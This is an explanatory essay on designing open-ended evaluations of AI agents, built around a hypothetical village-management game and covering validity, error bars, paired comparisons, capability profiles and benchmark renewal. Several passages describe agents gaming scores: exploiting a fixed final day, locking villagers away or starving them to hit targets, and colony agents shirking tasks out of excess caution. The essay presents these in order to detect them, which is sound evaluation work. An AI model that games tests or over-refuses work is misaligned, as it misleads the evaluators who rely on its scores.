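Defenders of observation reply that scores miss whatever nobody thought to score. Judged by deaths alone, the 50-agent colony improved greatly after the first night, but the record shows that the agents achieved much of this by staying indoors and giving up most of what they had set out to build. A count of finished buildings would have revealed the failure but not the reason, and probably nobody would have thought in advance to measure hours spent waiting in shelters.

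Reading transcripts can show researchers that caution might be a problem, but it can't reliably establish how common caution is or which model is the most cautious. To establish that, they would have to define caution, predict how much of it they will find and count it in new runs. Y Combinator has published the colony's files and activity data, so other people can at least look for evidence against its account.

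Goodhart's law would apply to such a count too. An agent trained to leave the shelter every night would score well on boldness even if it had nothing to do outside.

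## How to design an open-ended evaluation

Watching agents can suggest that they are too cautious, but checking this requires a test that could prove it wrong. The design decisions depend on one another, so it helps to follow one example. Suppose researchers want to know whether an agent can learn to run a small settlement in a world it hasn't seen. In their game, the player gives orders to 20 villagers, who farm, build, fall ill and quarrel. A generator makes the worlds and changes some of the rules in each, such as which crops survive frost, how illness spreads and what the neighbouring village will trade.

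### Stating the claim

"The agent is good at running settlements" is too vague to test. The team instead claims that, after a practice period in a world with unfamiliar rules, the agent's success rate is no more than ten percentage points below that of people who play video games but are new to this one. Success means that at least 18 of the 20 villagers are alive at the end and the stores hold ten days' food.

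Even a perfect result would support a claim only about worlds from this generator. Extending that claim to real organisations would require evidence that the test measures what it is said to measure (construct validity). *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) used 29 expert reviewers to examine 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used error estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review does not cover benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper.

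Construct validity has several parts, and the team can check each of them:

| Kind of validity | What it requires | Check for the settlement test |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The tasks cover every important part of the ability | List the parts (food, housing, illness, disputes, trade) and count the worlds that depend on each |
| Convergent | Scores agree with other tests of the same ability | Compare with results in an unrelated management game |
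| Discriminant | Scores differ from tests of other abilities | Compare with a quiz on farming and a test of reading the game's menus |
| Predictive | Scores predict later performance elsewhere | Have the same agents plan supplies for a real volunteer kitchen |

Designers should check convergent and discriminant validity together. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that benchmarks measuring one ability should agree with one another, and that the pattern of agreement should also separate that ability from others. If settlement scores correlate with the farming quiz as closely as with the other management game, the test may mostly measure what agents have read. These checks need many agents. With eight, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 to pass the usual 5% threshold, and the team couldn't tell a correlation of 0.8 from one of 0.6.

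Bean and colleagues also recommend testing for skills that a benchmark requires but isn't meant to measure. An agent that misreads the map will let people starve even if it plans well. The team could check for this with a five-minute exercise in reading the map and giving simple orders, and report such failures separately.

The sample of tasks can also mislead. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score wouldn't predict how the model handles larger numbers. A generator that rarely produced a hard winter and an epidemic together would have a similar flaw, because a settlement most needs its leader when two things go wrong at once.

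### Choosing what to open

The team is testing a claim about unfamiliar worlds, so it varies the world and keeps the task and the main criterion fixed. The fixed criterion lets the team compare agents with people, while agents can still choose their own methods. For example, an agent could succeed by giving up farming and living by trade. The team also shows judges pairs of finished settlements and asks which one they would rather live in, but reports these verdicts separately because judges' standards can drift.

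An agent can still exploit any feature that all the hidden worlds share. If every game in the settlement test ended on day 30, an agent could slaughter the breeding animals and count the seed corn as food on day 29, and this would work in every hidden world.

*Bad Genius* (2026), a study of automatic harness improvement, keeps the held-out tasks but also varies the protocol. It ends each game on a day between 25 and 40 that the player doesn't know in advance, and changes the order of the menus and the wording of the reports. If an agent's success rate falls sharply when only these details change, the agent was relying on them.

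### Fixing the limits

Changing the harness can affect a score more than changing the model, so the team publishes one harness and uses it for its main comparison. The game waits for each order, so fast reactions give no advantage. A player gets 100 orders for practice and 400 for the scored game.

*OpenGameEval* (2026), a benchmark set in the game platform Roblox, shows a useful way to check such limits. It stops each attempt after 300 seconds or 200 tool uses, and reports how attempts ended. In 98.6% of the main attempts, the model stopped by itself, and none reached the tool limit, so the limits had little direct effect on the results. But if half of the failed settlements had run out of orders, the test would partly measure how sparingly a model uses orders, and the team would have to raise the limit or change its claim.

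An evaluation also needs a rule for what agents can remember from one task to the next. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) ran each task in a fresh workspace, with no conversation or files from earlier tasks. The settlement test also clears an agent's memory between worlds, but within a world it lets the agent keep its notes from practice for the scored game. If notes carried over between worlds, an agent would start its last world with notes from all the others. Learning across many worlds is worth testing, but people who play only one world would be a poor comparison for it.

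Cost is the hardest limit to set fairly. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) points out that a score at one fixed budget can understate a system's ability or change which of two systems ranks higher. One agent may rank first when both have $5 of computing per world, and the other when both have $50. Testing both budgets on a quarter of the worlds would show whether the ranking changes, and would cost less than testing both on every world.

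### Testing people

People play under the same rules as the AI, with the same number of orders and the same practice. Many benchmarks give too little information for readers to check this. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined 101 reports on benchmarks for models that interpret images. Forty-nine had a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit for the human participants.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, calls for the number of participants, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them, what resources they could use and any differences between their test and the AI's. These requirements suit a game equally well. For the settlement test, the most important qualification is experience, because people who have spent years playing colony-building games would set a much higher standard than people who play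 only football games.

The team can't erase a person's memory between worlds, so each person plays only one. The team counts anyone who gives up as a failure. If it left those people out, as ARC-AGI-3 does when it sets the baseline for each level, it would compare the agent only with people who kept going.

### How many worlds

The team's first plan is to use 50 worlds. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from all the questions that someone could have asked. The standard error of a success rate $p$ over $n$ independent worlds, and the 95% interval, are then

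$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}, \qquad p \pm 1.96 \times \text{SE}.$$

If the agent succeeds in 30 of the 50 worlds, $p$ is 0.6 and the standard error is $\sqrt{0.24/50}$, or about 0.069. The interval is 60% plus or minus 14 points, so the agent's true success rate could easily be 50% or 70%. For a margin of 5 points, the team would need

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.24}{0.05^2} \approx 370$$

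worlds.

These figures assume the worlds are independent. If the generator produced ten sets of rules and five maps for each, an agent that misunderstood one set would probably fail on all five of its maps. In the worst case, the 50 worlds would give only as much information as ten independent ones, and the margin of error would be 30 points instead of 14. Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test. Generating a new set of rules for every world avoids the problem and takes no extra work, since a program writes the rules.

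The standard error formula is also unreliable for small samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that it usually makes error bars too narrow when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions. For example, an agent that succeeds in all 50 worlds gets a standard error of zero, although an agent with a true success rate of 94% would do the same in about one of every 22 runs of the test.

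### Running both agents in the same worlds

Comparing two agents adds their errors together. If each plays its own 50 worlds and succeeds in about 60% of them, the margin on the difference is 19 points. Some of that error comes from luck with the worlds, because one agent may get milder winters. If both play the same worlds, this luck largely cancels out:

$$\text{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2r\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B}.$$

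Here $r$ is the correlation between the two agents' results, which is high if they tend to fail in the same worlds. With $r = 0.5$, the margin drops from 19 points to 14. Each agent would have to play 100 worlds to get the same precision if they played separate ones. This reduction seems to be typical. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of language models on shared questions and found that the error on the difference was usually about as large as the error on one model's own score. A correlation of 0.5 gives this result for two equally good agents.

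Suppose the results in the 50 shared worlds are as follows:

| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 22 | 8 |
| A fails | 2 | 18 |

Agent A succeeds in 30 of 50 worlds and agent B in 24, but the team shouldn't call A better on this evidence. The agents' results differ in only ten worlds, with A succeeding in eight and B in two. If the agents were equally good, each of those ten would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would occur 11% of the time. The usual formula makes A appear better because it gives a margin of error just under the 12-point difference. Public rankings often contain gaps that are no more reliable. *evalci* (2026) reanalysed one comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models weren't statistically significant.

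Running each world twice also reduces the effect of luck, since an agent can make different choices in the same world. In one of Miller's examples, where the chance of answering a question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100%, a second attempt at each question cuts the variance by a third. Using those extra attempts on new questions instead would halve it. New worlds are therefore better when they add no expense, but repeats become attractive when each new world requires paying another player for the human baseline.

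### A profile before a total

Readers can't tell from a success rate of 58% which settlements the agent can run. The team therefore first reports deaths, food stores, housing, unresolved disputes, orders used and cost, along with how much each varies across worlds. It publishes a single total last, because combining the measures differently can reverse a ranking.

A capability profile goes further by linking results to what each world demands. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rates every task on 18 demands, including logical reasoning, social understanding and several kinds of knowledge. Ratings run from 0, which means the task doesn't need the ability, to 5 and beyond. A written rubric describes each level with three examples. GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and on a sample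 its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the ratings five people had agreed on.

To find a model's level on one demand, Zhou and colleagues use only the tasks where no other demand is rated higher. They plot the model's success rate at each level of the demand and fit a falling curve. The model's level is the point where the curve crosses 50%. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has a level of 4.3 for knowledge of natural sciences, so it should succeed on about half of the questions at that level, more of the easier ones and fewer of the harder ones.

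The same method works for settlements. Suppose the team uses 200 worlds, 40 at each of five levels of planning, and planning is the greatest demand in all of them:

| Planning demand | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes in 40 worlds | 38 | 34 | 26 | 14 | 4 |
| Success rate | 95% | 85% | 65% | 35% | 10% |

The curve crosses 50% about halfway between levels 3 and 4, so the agent's planning level is 3.5. If the next set of worlds had twice as many at level 5, the same agent's overall success rate would fall from 58% to 50%, but its planning level would still be 3.5.

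A profile can also explain and predict failures. An agent with level 3.5 planning and level 4.5 social understanding will probably fail in a world that needs level 5 planning and level 2 social understanding, likely because its planning is too weak. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the *Nature* version of the work, reports that the method predicted success or failure on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o.

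Zhou and colleagues' predictor is less accurate on less familiar kinds of task. They paired each question that a model had answered correctly with one it hadn't, and checked how often the predictor gave the correctly answered question the higher chance of success. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The predictor was right 84% of the time on questions like those it had learned from, 81% on new tasks and 75% on entirely new benchmarks. All of the questions were text, and few required an agent to act over many steps, so a settlement task differs more from what the predictor learned from than any of these questions did.

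A detailed profile also needs a lot of data. If the team divided its 200 worlds evenly among four abilities, each ability would have ten worlds per level, and a success rate of 65% at one level would have a margin of error of about 30 points. Fitting one curve through all five levels reduces the error, but 200 worlds would still be too few to measure 18 abilities. Measuring three or four, chosen in advance, is more realistic.

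### Reading the transcripts

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that testers have to study what agents did as well as how they scored. A score can be too high because an agent took shortcuts, or too low because the test was faulty. For example, an agent could keep a villager alive by locking them in a cellar for the whole game, or meet the food target by refusing to feed anyone for the last two days. The success rate would not reveal either shortcut.

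*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) found errors that could make benchmark scores too high or too low. The official code for TAU-bench, a test of customer-service agents, included a sample agent whose instructions contained real examples from the test. On two other benchmarks, over 60% of failed attempts gave a final answer that broke an explicit instruction. Some of those agents may have been able to do the work but not to report it in the required way.

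For the settlement test, a language model can mark suspicious passages in the transcripts, and people who don't know which agent they are reading about then decide what the passages mean. If 10% of the successes involve a trick, a random sample of 30 successful transcripts has a 96% chance of including at least one that does. A sample that size is enough to discover the trick but not to measure how common it is, because three cases in 30 are consistent with a true share anywhere from 2% to 27%. Once the readers find a trick, they should therefore check every success for it. The team reports the success rate both with and without the games that used it.

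Sometimes it is hard to tell whether the agent did anything wrong. Keeping villagers indoors during an epidemic is good government, but keeping them there for a month to avoid every risk is closer to gaming the evaluation. The team can write down examples of both before the runs, but it won't anticipate every case. If it publishes the disputed transcripts, other people can challenge its judgments.

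### What would count against the claim

Before running the evaluation, the team publishes which results would support the claim and which would count against it. Otherwise, the team could see a disappointing result and then find a reason to accept it.

The ten-point margin in the claim determines how many worlds the test needs. The team will accept the claim only if the whole 95% interval for the agent's success rate minus people's lies above −10. If people and the agent agree about as much on which worlds are hard as two language models do, 92 worlds give a margin of ten points. But an agent exactly as good as people would then pass only half the time, because it would fail whenever luck put it slightly behind. About 190 worlds raise its chance of passing to 80%, so the team settles on 200. People and models may well find different worlds hard, in which case the margin will be wider than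 the seven points in these examples:

| Agent minus people | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| +1 point | −6 to +8 | Supports the claim |
| −6 points | −13 to +1 | Undecided |
| −20 points | −27 to −13 | Counts against the claim |

In the middle row, the agent could be as good as people or 13 points worse. Researchers often treat a result like this, where the difference isn't statistically significant, as proof that the two are equal.

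The human baseline is the expensive part. At ARC Prize's rate of $115 per person for 90 minutes, testing 200 people would cost $23,000. A team that can't afford this should widen the margin in its claim before the test.

To check whether the agent learns from practice, the team runs it a second time in each world but deletes its practice notes before the scored game. If the agent does just as well without them, the test hasn't shown that it learns from practice. The agent might have worked out the rules during the scored game, or the rules might have been too familiar for practice to matter.

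The test itself could also be faulty. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes two safeguards that transfer easily: comparing two samples from the same model, where any difference must be noise, and including a change with a known effect. The team could enter one agent under two names, and a third time with a quarter of its orders. If the results differed greatly between the identical agents, or did not differ between the normal agent and the handicapped one, nobody should trust the test's result on the claim.

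### Renewing the hidden worlds

The team publishes 20 example worlds and keeps the 200 test worlds hidden. Like ARC Prize's semi-private games, the hidden worlds may leak over time, and developers will learn from the scores what kind of world to prepare for. The team therefore plans to replace most of the worlds every six months, and promises to do so sooner if the best agents succeed in more than 90% of them. Waiting longer would be a problem because the results of a nearly saturated test depend on details of the analysis. METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier ones.

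Renewing the worlds makes the test harder to optimise for, but scores from different versions are no longer directly comparable. If the best agent scores 58% in spring and 66% in autumn, the agents may have improved or the autumn worlds may be easier. Even revisions by experts can change results considerably. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. When METR expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and retested 14 of its 33 models, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). The estimated doubling time for horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

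METR considers the new tasks an improvement, and the new estimates generally fall within the old margins of error. But combining old and new figures gives a measure of progress that neither set of tasks supports. The time horizon rose about 16-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on the old tasks and 59-fold on the new ones, using the same version of GPT-4 for both. Comparing the old GPT-4 figure with the new GPT-5 figure would give a 25-fold rise. A similar problem affects a composite index of model capability that *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) examined. Its publisher had changed the scale at least five times without changing the name. After such a change, a model's score was typically between 56% and 88% of its earlier score.

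### Anchors and their weaknesses

*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) explains that educational testers connect two versions of a test through either shared questions or shared examinees, and calls both anchors. The settlement team could keep 40 of the 200 worlds for another season, or run the same older agents in both seasons' worlds.

Suppose five old agents succeed 60% of the time in the spring worlds and 50% in the autumn ones. The agents haven't changed, so the autumn worlds must be harder. The team corrects for this by adjusting the odds of success, because adding ten points to every autumn score would turn 95% into 105%. The old agents' odds fell from 1.5 to 1, so the team multiplies a new agent's autumn odds by 1.5. An autumn score of 58% then corresponds to about 67% in spring, and 95% to about 97%.

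Without anchors, this correction is impossible. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) describes the two versions of Hugging Face's language model ranking as disconnected for this reason, although one benchmark that partly appears in both could still link them.

Anchor worlds work only if they stay the same, which gives developers more time to learn them. Suppose a new agent succeeds in 80% of the anchor worlds and 58% of the new ones. The new worlds may be harder, in which case the team should raise the agent's score. But the anchor worlds may also have leaked, in which case raising the score would reward the leak. The team can find out by testing old agents that were finished before any leak and so can't have trained on the leaked worlds. If these agents do equally well in both sets, a leak is the better explanation.

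Using old agents also causes problems. METR couldn't retest some models because their makers had withdrawn them. Models with downloadable weights avoid this, but they are usually weaker than the best commercial models. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) warns that a set of anchor questions may include too few of the right difficulty for a model whose ability is outside the range of the models used to choose the questions. Similarly, testing five agents that succeed in 20% to 60% of worlds reveals little about how hard the new worlds are for an agent that succeeds in 95%.

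A link based on only a few anchors is also imprecise. Costa studied two links between versions of AI tests, one based on seven shared systems and the other on six. These links could reliably detect the scale stretching or shrinking only if it changed by about 25% or more. Detecting a 10% change would take roughly 23 to 31 systems, although choosing systems that cover the whole range of scores could reduce that number. Errors also build up from season to season. If each link adds an independent error of 4 points, a comparison across four links has an error of 8 points.

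Clear version numbers at least warn readers about this. *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), a translation benchmark that compares new models with 20 fixed "anchor" models, has three kinds of update. Scores stay comparable after an error is fixed and roughly comparable after some of the anchors change, but they can't be compared directly after a switch to a new set of anchors. The settlement team could likewise start a new series when it changes its definition of success.

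How many worlds to replace each season depends on what people want to learn from the test. Someone choosing between two agents today needs fresh worlds but not last year's scores, so replacing every world would be best. Someone tracking progress over five years needs the anchors, even though the oldest worlds will become the least trustworthy. With 160 new worlds and 40 anchors, the team can rank agents within a season on the new worlds alone, and use the anchors only to look for changes between seasons that are too large to be the result of a leak or a weak link between seasons.
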